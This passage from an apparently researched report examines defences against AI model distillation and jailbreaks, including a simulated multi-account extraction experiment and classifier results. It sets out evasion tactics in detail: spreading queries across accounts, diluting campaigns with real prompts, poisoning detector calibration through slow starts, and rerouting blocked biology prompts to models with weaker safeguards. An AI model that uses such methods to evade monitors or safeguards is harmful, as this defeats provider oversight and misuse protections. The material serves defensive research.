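Opinions differ on how much distillation matters. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe it as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further. Query counts measure what a company took but not how much its model improved, so they can't settle this question.

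### The defences of October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times, the figure refers to Claude's reasoning, of which distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. They can still collect ordinary answers. The range is wide. If a campaign had previously obtained reasoning from 770,000 exchanges, a 90% cut would leave 77,000 and a 99% cut would leave 7,700.

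Anthropic can measure only the extraction it recognises, so a campaign it missed would be absent from the figures both before and after the defences were introduced. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the results rest on internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

A drop at one company may also mean that the attackers have moved elsewhere. Z.ai had earlier tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of its safeguards. Anthropic reports that Z.ai employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This is one reason the agencies want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare their evidence.

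The new defences limit the movement of reasoning data between accounts, use a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and penalise persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges. According to Clubic, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. At Alibaba's peak rate, two hours would be enough for about 250,000 exchanges.

The Straits Times, The Tribune and Clubic all report a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, without saying whether it is per request or per account. It is probably per request, because the classifier judges requests. At a rate of exactly 0.1%, a developer whose agent sends 1,000 harmless requests a day would then lose an average of one a day. If the rate were per account, it would affect one in every 1,000 honest customers.

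What such a rate means depends strongly on the size of the campaign. If Claude received a billion harmless requests a day and the classifier blocked 0.1% of them, it would raise a million false alarms daily. If it also blocked 90% of extraction attempts, a campaign of 3 million attempts a day would add 2.7 million true alarms, for a precision of 73%. A campaign of 30,000 attempts a day would add 27,000, for a precision of 2.6%. The base-rate problem is therefore less severe for very large campaigns, but smaller ones remain hard to separate from the false alarms.

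To make repeated attempts expensive, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. But even at a dollar per request, the trial of 12,000 requests would have cost only about $12,000, which is little for a company that trains large models. Honest customers may also have to pay when the classifier blocks them by mistake. Anthropic loses revenue too, and reports that it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

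Some developers also have to rewrite their software. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule under which the API returns an error if a program sends back Claude's encrypted reasoning after changing the conversation that led to it. Legitimate programs also make such changes, for example to save space by summarising old messages. Developers can switch to features that Anthropic provides for this purpose. They can also let the API discard the reasoning, but then Claude may need many more tokens to finish the task.

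This restriction applies whether or not an alarm has been raised, so it affects honest developers as well as distillers. Anthropic first applied it to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most distillation among new accounts. It has since extended it to all API accounts that use its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can now use it, so it is harder for a banned distiller to continue from saved transcripts on a new account.

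When Anthropic responds to an alarm, it has options other than a ban. It may ask for proof of identity if it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Honest customers can usually clear themselves by providing that proof.

The agencies also recommend that providers secretly give suspected distillers subtly altered answers or route them to a weaker model, Help Net Security reports. This makes the harvested data less useful without alerting the attacker. But the agencies also found that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer flagged by mistake is less likely to run these tests and may unknowingly rely on the worse answers. The provider then gets fewer complaints, which are one of the few ways it could learn that the alarm was false.

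## An experiment: finding coordinated accounts in one million chat turns

Anthropic linked many of the accounts behind the distillation campaigns through shared payment methods, proxies or prompts. An attacker can remove most of these links by paying for a separate card, address and connection for each account. The model's operator then has only the queries to examine, and each account may send no more of them than an ordinary customer does. Whether the operator can still detect the campaign depends on how similar the accounts' queries are.

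### Testing one account at a time

Early detectors for model extraction looked for unnatural patterns within a single account. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, expected the distances between a customer's ordinary images to do the same. An attacker makes many queries by altering earlier ones by a fixed amount, so too many of the distances are the same size.

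For each new image a customer sends, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest stored image from that customer that the model put in the same class. Once it has more than 100 distances, it computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 if the distances fit a bell curve and lower if they don't. For a classifier of handwritten digits, Juuti and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.96. Harmless sequences raised no alarms, and PRADA caught one attack after 120 queries and another after 130. A third attack took 5,560 queries to catch because it began with about 5,000 random images.

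The results for traffic signs were less clear. A threshold low enough to avoid all false alarms missed one of four attacks. A higher threshold caught that attack after 440 queries, but also raised many false alarms on successive pictures taken from a car approaching a sign, much as Blacklight did on surveillance stills.

Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker could restore the bell curve by adding at least three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. They also acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts could evade PRADA by spreading the queries among them. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FlowGuard* with 200 attack queries. PRADA flagged 83 to 84% of them when they came from one client and none when they came from 100, since two queries per client are too few to test. FlowGuard judges each query separately, so spreading the queries made no difference.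 But it also flagged 17% of harmless images, which would give any busy service more false alarms than it could handle.

PRADA also transfers badly from images to text. When Liu, Guo and Dong applied it to language model queries, it flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms didn't help distinguish between them.

### Comparing a window of traffic with the past

An operator can pool all users' queries instead of analyzing each account separately. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reported that no extraction detector yet combined queries across users, and warned that such a detector could leak information about those users.

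Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, pool 1,500 queries into a window and ask whether its mix of subjects differs from past harmless traffic. They first turn each query into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then compare the window with a past sample of the same size, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

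difference = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose the average similarity within the past sample is 0.48. If the window is equally varied and covers the same subjects, the average within the window and the average between the window and the past sample will also be about 0.48, so the difference will be about zero. If half the window consists of similar maths problems, the average within the window might rise to 0.60 and the average between the window and the past sample might fall to 0.42. The difference would then be 0.60 + 0.48 − (2 × 0.42), or 0.24.

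Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of harmless samples and set the threshold at the difference that 5% of the pairs exceeded. In use, only 0.3% of harmless windows raised an alarm. The rate was below 5% because the detector averages each window's difference over 20 past samples, which reduces random variation, while the calibration used single comparisons. With one past sample per window, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%.

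The detector caught 59.0% of windows in which 5% of the queries were hostile, 93.7% of those with 10%, and all of those with 25% or more. It needs large windows. In a smaller test with 5% hostile queries, it caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of windows of 100, which each contained five hostile queries.

These tests were easier than real traffic in one respect, because the harmless queries didn't drift from week to week. Liu and colleagues drew them at random from fixed collections, such as film reviews or medical questions. When Khilar ran the same kind of test on weeks of real chat traffic, with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the false alarm rate was 11.6%.

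### Fifty planted accounts

Khilar wanted to know whether queries alone can reveal a joint campaign when an operator has failed to link the accounts in any other way. The harmless traffic came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. Users got free access to the models in return for sharing what they wrote. According to *WildChat* (2024), the first large release contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Khilar used the English messages from users, about one million.

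WildChat has no account names, so Khilar treated each scrambled internet address as an account, which is only roughly right. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studies a later release, removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks or were unusually busy. They were fewer than 0.2% of all addresses but accounted for about a fifth of the conversations. If hundreds of students share a university network's address, they would count as one account, and its activity could look very odd.

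Khilar developed the detectors on 24 weeks of this traffic. Repeatedly adjusting a detector on the same weeks can make it look better than it is, so Khilar then fixed every setting and ran a single test on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that had not been used in the design. Khilar used the 31 weeks before the test period only for calibration.

Each simulated campaign replaced 50 harmless accounts with its own. Together, the campaign's accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, no more than a typical harmless account. Plain campaigns sent maths problems from a public training set, and diluted campaigns replaced half of these with real chat prompts. Khilar counted a detection only if the alarm went off with the campaign present but not for the same traffic without it.

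### How the monitor looks for a group

The monitor first makes a topic fingerprint for each account by turning the account's queries into embeddings and applying several hundred random probes, each sensitive to a different direction in the space of topics. Queries on one subject affect a probe in the same direction, so their effects add up, while the effects of queries on scattered subjects largely cancel out.

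It then compares each fingerprint with traffic from the preceding four weeks. If many people have been asking about exams all month, another account that does so shouldn't stand out. This leaves the account's deviation from recent traffic, which has a size and a direction.

Next, the monitor searches for accounts that deviate in the same direction. Khilar's basic detector gives more weight to large deviations, which an attacker can exploit through dilution. Suppose that a chemistry student deviates by 12 units towards chemistry and each of 50 hostile accounts deviates by 10 units towards maths. If the attacker replaces half of each account's queries with ordinary prompts, each hostile account's deviation falls to about 5 units, and the student dominates the search. The hostile accounts all still deviate towards maths, so a variant that Khilar calls "hollowed selection" ignores the size of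 deviations and compares only their directions. Another variant examines up to 20 groups instead of one.

The monitor scores the group it finds. The score is high if the queries concentrate on a broad topic but are not near-copies of one another. Harmless groups often send near-copies, for instance when a company's staff all use the same template.

Finally, the monitor compares the score with scores from whole past weeks and raises an alarm if it exceeds 99% of them. Setting the threshold once, on early weeks, failed because it raised alarms in 12% of later harmless weeks. Shuffling queries among accounts can produce any number of artificial weeks, but it also breaks up every school class and office in the data, which makes the resulting threshold too low for real traffic.

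### Results on the untouched weeks

The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm. The first row gives the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. The alarms in the last two rows are also false, since a team testing a model is harmless.

| Traffic that week | Basic detector | Direction only | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plain campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
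| Half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Random real prompts only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless team testing a model from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless team testing a model from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

Tests that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of plain campaigns on the development weeks, so comparing accounts helps. The direction-only detector was the only one of the three to catch diluted campaigns. It caught 50% to 96% of them, depending on the random draw, the embedding model and whether the monitor saw a sample of accounts or the whole week. The basic detector caught 21% of diluted campaigns on the development weeks but none here, which shows why the second test was necessary.

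A false-alarm rate of about 2% per week is roughly one false alarm a year. If one week in ten contained a plain campaign, the basic detector's precision would be about 84%, far higher than that of a detector that judges millions of queries separately. The estimate is rough because all the false alarms came from two or three of the 17 weeks.

An alarm identifies only part of the campaign. On the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts flagged by the basic detector were hostile, but it found only 12 to 31% of the campaign's 50 accounts, or about 6 to 15. An attacker could also choose which accounts are caught. When Khilar gave the most distinctive queries to five accounts, the basic detector flagged those five and none of the other 45. The direction-only detector still found about half of those 45.

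*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) therefore looks at how a campaign divides its requests among accounts. An attacker might run eight programs that share 40 API keys, with a common counter that assigns each request to the next key in turn. The order in which the keys were used wouldn't depend on what the requests were about.

### Harmless groups that behave like a campaign

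A search for the most coordinated group of accounts will find one every week, even when there is no attack, because some coordination is harmless. For example, a class may share homework, or a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. A campaign therefore raises an alarm only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless groups of past weeks.

If some harmless groups behave exactly like the campaign, no detector that sees only queries can do well. Let p be the chance that such a group appears in a given week, and let a be the detector's false-alarm rate per week. Suppose that the detector raises an alarm in a share d of the weeks that contain such a group. These weeks alone produce false alarms at a rate of p × d, which cannot exceed the total rate a, so d is at most a/p. A week with the campaign looks the same as a week with the harmless group, provided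 the group's presence is unrelated to the rest of the traffic. The detector therefore catches the campaign at the same rate d:

detection rate ≤ a / p

If a is 1% and a matching class of students appears in half of all weeks, no detector can catch more than 2% of campaigns. If such a class appears in 5% of weeks, the limit is 20%. If it appears in fewer than 1% of weeks, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. An operator can raise the limit by tolerating more false alarms, but that means flagging more students.

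Khilar found that the monitors detect an unusual shift of topic rather than extraction. A harmless team running a standard set of maths questions through the model from three or ten accounts set off the basic detector in 79 to 80% of development weeks, about as often as a distillation campaign did. The team and the distiller send much the same queries but use the answers differently, so an operator would have to contact the customers or check their account data to tell them apart.

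The same property makes broad campaigns hard to detect. On the development weeks, the basic detector caught 62% of campaigns that used programming questions but only 1% of those that used a general-purpose collection of instructions. The campaigns that Anthropic reported often concentrated on a narrow skill, which should make them easier to detect this way, unless they relay real customers' requests, as Moonshot did. If relayed requests have the same mix as everyone else's, a matching group is present every week, so p is 1 and the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate. Khilar did not simulate a relay. One that forwarded only its customers' most valuable requests might still stand out.

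Coordination among harmless accounts also changes over time. Khilar measured it by comparing the strongest shared direction in each real week with the strongest after that week's queries were shuffled among accounts. The ratio was 1.14 on the development weeks, barely above chance, and rose to 2.22 on the untouched weeks. An operator would need to measure it repeatedly on its own traffic.

### How many useful queries can hide

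The hardest campaign to detect uses prompts that real users have already sent and slightly increases the share that the attacker finds useful. Suppose that a share s of ordinary queries are useful to the attacker, who sends n queries in all. About s × n of them would be useful even if the attacker behaved exactly like everyone else. If the attacker adds m more, the evidence per query is about (m/n)² / (2s(1 − s)), so over all n queries it comes to m² / (2s(1 − s)n). An ideal monitor raises the alarm when the total reaches about ln(1/a), as in the formula for the delay of a sequential test. Solving for m gives the number of extra useful queries the attacker can add by then:

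m = √(2s(1 − s) × n × ln(1/a))

In WildChat, 1.48% of harmless queries were about the kind of maths the attacker wanted. A campaign of 1,640 queries a week sends 19,680 in twelve weeks, and about 291 of these would be useful maths questions if the campaign had the same mix of topics as harmless traffic. When *a* is 1%, the formula allows about 51 more. The standard deviation of this count is about 17, so the attacker can exceed the usual number by three standard deviations.

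This is a *square-root law*. An attacker who continues four times as long can hide only twice as many extra queries, about 103 in 48 weeks. The calculation assumes the monitor knows which accounts to watch, as an operator might after linking them through payment data. A monitor that has to find the accounts first would miss more.

### Rare accounts and slow starts

Hostile accounts made up at least a tenth of the traffic in the main tests. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 hostile accounts would be 0.05%. Khilar tried larger populations and found no detector that was both accurate and properly calibrated when hostile accounts made up 2.5% or less of the population.

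The main problem was finding the hostile accounts. In populations that Khilar pooled from different weeks, the basic detector caught every plain campaign when 20% of accounts were hostile and none when 0.5% were. It missed the smaller campaigns because it picked other accounts; the 50 hostile accounts, scored together, exceeded the threshold in every population. The variant that examines up to 20 groups found 93 to 100% of plain campaigns in populations of up to 10,000, but only when its thresholds were set from the test traffic itself, which an operator couldn't do. With realistic thresholds, its false-alarm rate was at least 5%.

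Account data can help with this search. For example, shared payment cards might expose 30% of a campaign's accounts. When Khilar started with that share and added the accounts whose queries deviated in the most similar direction, the method recovered 96 to 100% of the campaign. The test favoured the method, because Khilar also gave it the campaign's size. But the result suggests that query monitoring is better at finding the rest of a campaign than at finding its first accounts.

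A patient attacker can also corrupt the calibration. In one test, the campaign started small and grew steadily during the eight weeks before it reached full volume, so the history treated as harmless included its traffic. The direction-only detector then caught 32% of plain campaigns, down from 98%, and the basic detector caught 2%, down from 80%. A longer history offers little protection because the threshold is the score that 1% of past weeks exceed. The attacker's own scores can set that threshold once more than 1% of the history is contaminated, and a single contaminated week in 31 is about 3%.

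Liu and colleagues found that contamination can cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. When 5% of their past sample was hostile, the detector treated a 5% hostile share as normal. It caught 0.3% of windows with that share, down from 59.7%, and flagged 62.7% of clean windows because they lacked the hostile queries. An operator can compare new traffic with an old, trusted sample, but ordinary traffic drifts away from it over time. In Khilar's development tests, using such a sample raised the basic detector's detection rate against a slow start from 12% to 44%, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

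An operator can also test a suspicious group by slowing its accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether similar accounts take over the work. The test doesn't depend on past traffic, so an attacker can't corrupt it in advance. In Khilar's simulations, the test took twelve weeks and caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the group. It also flagged 82 to 98% of harmless teams whose software switches to another account when one slows down.

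*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) changes how a model draws its random choices, so that answers pooled from many accounts train a worse copy while each honest user's answers stay as good as before. This defense does not require detecting the coordinated accounts.

### What hiding costs the attacker

An attacker who avoids every alarm may still collect too little to be useful. Khilar measured this by training a small language model of 360 million parameters, the student, on the prompts and answers each campaign would have collected. Before this training, the student solved only 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. The table gives its improvement after 3,000 queries.

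| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Share of the plain campaign's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain maths problems | 10.4 | 100% |
| Half ordinary prompts | 7.6 | 73% |
| Maths problems rewritten to sound like real users | 4.4 | 42% |
| Real users' prompts, half of them about maths | 2.2 | 21% |

The last two campaigns evaded every detector, so in this test an attacker who wanted to stay hidden gave up at least 58% of the gain. Attackers who diluted their campaigns gave up less, but the direction-only detector caught about half or more of those campaigns.

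The model that rewrote the prompts had only 1.5 billion parameters, which limited the quality of the rewrites. A classifier accepted 395 of the 5,000 rewrites as typical of real users. An attacker with a current frontier model could probably do much better, so hiding would take less effort.

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who chose queries that resembled harmless traffic. Detection fell from 84% to 70% in windows where 5% of queries were hostile, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. The detector still caught every window in which at least 10% of queries were hostile.

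Even an early alarm can leave the attacker with much of the benefit. The basic detector typically caught a plain campaign in its first week. By then the campaign had sent 1,640 queries, enough to gain 8.8 points, compared with 15.9 from 10,000 queries. An anytime-valid test took three weeks, and by then the gain was 12.7 points.

The 42% figure is uncertain because it comes from one small student model, two training runs and one set of 400 problems, on which 4.4 points is about 18 problems. The answers came from existing datasets and logs rather than a live model under attack. The traffic was consumer chat, but distillers often use an API, where harmless companies may send far more repetitive queries.

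How much the student loses when ordinary prompts are mixed in also depends on what it can already do. A different student, with 500 million parameters, gained 9.8 points from just 100 maths questions, apparently because it already had the skill and needed only to learn the format of the answers. Mixing in ordinary prompts didn't reduce its gain. A company that relays its own customers' requests has a further advantage, since it gets a constant supply of natural prompts without writing any.

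## Classifiers against jailbreaks: judging the prompt, the answer and the account

Copying a language model takes thousands of queries, but a jailbreak can cause harm with a single answer. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also run separate classifiers that check each conversation and can stop it. The prompt can show that someone is attempting a jailbreak, and the answer shows whether the attempt worked. The model's activations may show this before it writes any text. The account's history shows whether the same customer has tried before.

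### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters of this kind, aimed mainly at questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains them. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules that divides topics into permitted and forbidden. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

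A language model without safety training then writes example requests for each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples and disguises some of them with known jailbreak techniques. Another model generates new attacks. To limit false alarms, the developers add harmless text collected from contractors. If a new danger emerges, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

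Anthropic used these data to train two classifiers, both language models. One reads the prompt. The other reads the answer as the main model generates it and, after every token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Users can therefore read the answer as it appears instead of waiting for the whole text to be checked.

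This design makes false alarms harder to avoid. The system can't take back a decision to stop, so one high score anywhere blocks the rest of the answer, and an answer of 1,000 tokens gives the classifier 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm. To address this, Sharma and colleagues began training by grading the classifier on its score at each token, then gradually switched to its highest score so far, which determines whether the system stops an answer.

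An answer filter's lead time is measured in tokens. In one test, the classifier flagged the harmful answers, but a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after each alarm, so the attacker appeared to have beaten the system completely.

### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on most questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

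The better-known results, published in early 2025, come from a later version with rules that covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with computer-generated attacks, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could plausibly be half as large or one and a half times as large. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to the full range of weapons, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%, more than four times as high. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

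In tests of the prototype on a sample of the attackers' prompts, jailbreaks succeeded 14% of the time when the model had only its safety training. Adding the prompt filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. The answer filter stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt filter. The filters were set strictly enough to refuse 44% of traffic, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a usable system would achieve.

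### Reading the question and the answer together

Judging prompts and answers separately can miss attacks, because some answers look harmless without the prompt and some prompts look harmless until the model begins to answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt, but this took 50% more compute. They then reduced the compute by having a lightweight classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final system, the lightweight classifier is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the main model's activations.

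The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
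| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is much clearer than the gain in security. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce three or four serious jailbreaks, but there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The testers' questions and rewards also changed during the testing. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

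Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Much of that drop came before the new design. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic. The final system refuses about a third less than that, but slightly more than the two designs in between.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. At these rates, out of 10 million exchanges, the probe would pass on 550,000 and the system would refuse about 5,000. This many false alarms from the probe are tolerable because the second stage clears 99% of them. But if 100 of the 10 million exchanges were real attacks, at most 2% of the refusals would be correct.

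### What activations add

For every token, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the exchange resembles the harmful ones in the training data. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for a medium-sized open model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

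Scores for single tokens are erratic, so the system averages them over neighbouring tokens. In training, the average covers 16 tokens. Suppose a positive average raises an alarm. If one token scores 10 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.25 and there is no alarm. If all 16 score 1, the average is 1 and the probe raises an alarm, even though no token had a very high score.

Activations exist as soon as the model starts processing the prompt, so a probe can raise an alarm before the user sees any of the answer. The probe also makes different mistakes from a text classifier, which is why combining the two worked better than combining two text classifiers. Anthropic argues that activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than outputs. That is plausible as long as attackers can't inspect the model, but the attacks on activation-based image detectors suggest it may not hold for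 a model anyone can download.

The probe alone let about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 jailbreak exchanges succeed when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Some attempts would have failed anyway, so the probe didn't necessarily detect the other 98.6%. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so scientists would face a disproportionate share of its false alarms.

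Activation-based detection did less well in an independent comparison. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a simple activation classifier on collections of prompts that were not in its training data. The classifier caught 59.5% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, while Llama Guard, a text classifier from Meta, caught 28.9% at 3.0%. Llama Guard did better on plainly worded harmful requests, catching 97.4% of them, compared with 64.7% for the activation classifier. An operator with 10 million harmless prompts a day would get 370,000 false alarms from the activation classifier. The gap between these results and Anthropic's may be due as much to the training data as to the method, since Anthropic trained its probe for one narrow field.

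Defenders can also use activations to stop jailbreaks, not just detect them. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) identified the layers of a model in which jailbreaks were easiest to recognise and made the model skip them. This stopped 78% of jailbreak prompts and left the answers to 94% of harmless prompts intact. However, they tested only one model, from which the safety training had been removed. A service that spoiled 6% of its answers to harmless prompts would also soon lose customers.

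Probes need recalibrating whenever the model changes. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the probe still ranks prompts in the same order, but more harmless ones cross the old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found this pattern in released model updates that were harmless. The usual measure of ranking accuracy barely moved, so checking it missed most of the failures. Re-estimating the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them.

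Long conversations cause a similar problem. According to Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes that work on short prompts often fail on long ones. New probe designs addressed this, but the probes also needed more varied training data to be reliable across many kinds of traffic. Google now uses probes in its Gemini models to guard against misuse. Like Anthropic, it got the best accuracy for the money by pairing them with a language model that reads the text.

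### Sampling several answers

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 10% of the time, a tester who looks at one answer will miss the problem nine times out of ten. With k independent answers, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 27% for three answers and 41% for five.

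Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, found in tests on four small models that one answer per prompt understated how often jailbreaks worked, and that about three answers revealed most of what they could observe. They report no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. The performance of their main detector, which uses word frequencies, depended heavily on which model's answers it was trained on. Trained on one model, it scored 0.95 out of 1 on a larger model from the same family but 0.52 on a model from another company, close to the 0.5 that guessing would score.

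Sampling is better suited to testing a model before release than to guarding it in service. Generating three answers takes about three times as much computation as generating one. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, checking three per prompt raises the false-alarm rate to nearly 3%. The operator does learn from sampling in advance that a prompt that failed once may later succeed unchanged.

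### Specialised filters and general models

An operator that doesn't build its own classifiers can use a ready-made filter or ask a general language model whether a prompt is harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares these options on a benchmark called BELLS, which contains 990 plainly worded prompts, ranging from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. The table shows six of the systems. Its figures come from the paper's breakdown by type of harm, because the paper's summary table appears to have its two detection columns swapped.

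| System | Type | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | False-alarm rate per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | Filter built on GPT-3.5 | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised filter | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised filter | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
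| LLM Guard | Specialised filter | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard caught four in five jailbreaks but almost no plain requests for the same harmful material. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such filters recognise the form of known jailbreaks rather than the harm. As support, they point to the many false alarms that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard raised on harmless questions phrased like jailbreaks. The low rates in the last column don't reflect these false alarms.

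The general models did better on the benchmark's combined score. But an operator with 10 million harmless prompts a day might still prefer a narrow filter, since GPT-4, at its false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag 150,000 of them. The systems also ran at different false-alarm rates, so a stricter threshold might change their ranking. BELLS covers only single prompts and did not include Constitutional Classifiers, which are general models given further training.

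Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answered requests that they classified as harmful when asked separately to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this for up to 30% of such prompts and Mistral Large for more than half. An operator could therefore stop some harmful answers by first asking the same model whether the request is harmful.

### Why a blocked attempt is a warning

A blocked jailbreak is an effect signal for the attempt that failed and a preparatory signal for the next one, like the forger's rejected licences. In the tests of Anthropic's final system, the one serious jailbreak came after 30 hours of work. If an attacker made all those attempts from one account, a provider that reviewed its alarms daily would have time to act before the first success. The testers could keep trying after a block, so their results measure the classifiers without any action by the provider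 against the account.

Counting blocks can separate persistent attackers from most customers. In their first test, Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active only if they had at least 15 queries and three blocks. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, an honest customer who sends 600 messages a month would be blocked about once every three months. A biologist could be blocked far more often, as could the pharmacist who keeps asking about lethal doses.

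A provider can respond to repeated blocks by reviewing the account, limiting its query rate, or sending all its exchanges to the classifier that uses more compute. It could also look for similar wording in other accounts and add variations of the blocked prompt to the training data. Explaining less about each block would give an attacker less information, but it would also make it harder for honest customers to rephrase a question or complain.

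Adding up evidence within a conversation is harder than counting blocks, because each message may look innocent. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a monitor that adds up evidence this way. It caught only 12% of successful jailbreaks and raised alarms in 15% of the other conversations, though some of those may have been failed jailbreaks.

One investigation in Anthropic's September 2026 report followed a request for help with a grant application, which the company's biology classifier blocked in May. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily. Although the classifier appeared to have blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

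The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology prompts to other companies' models with looser safeguards, and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. If the change worked, Anthropic would no longer receive the requests it would have blocked, and would lose the kind of evidence that had exposed the platform.

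### When the content doesn't reveal the intent

The chikungunya project could also have served vaccine research. Biologists call such work *dual-use* because the same knowledge can help treat a disease or cause one. Anthropic describes five dual-use cases and doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

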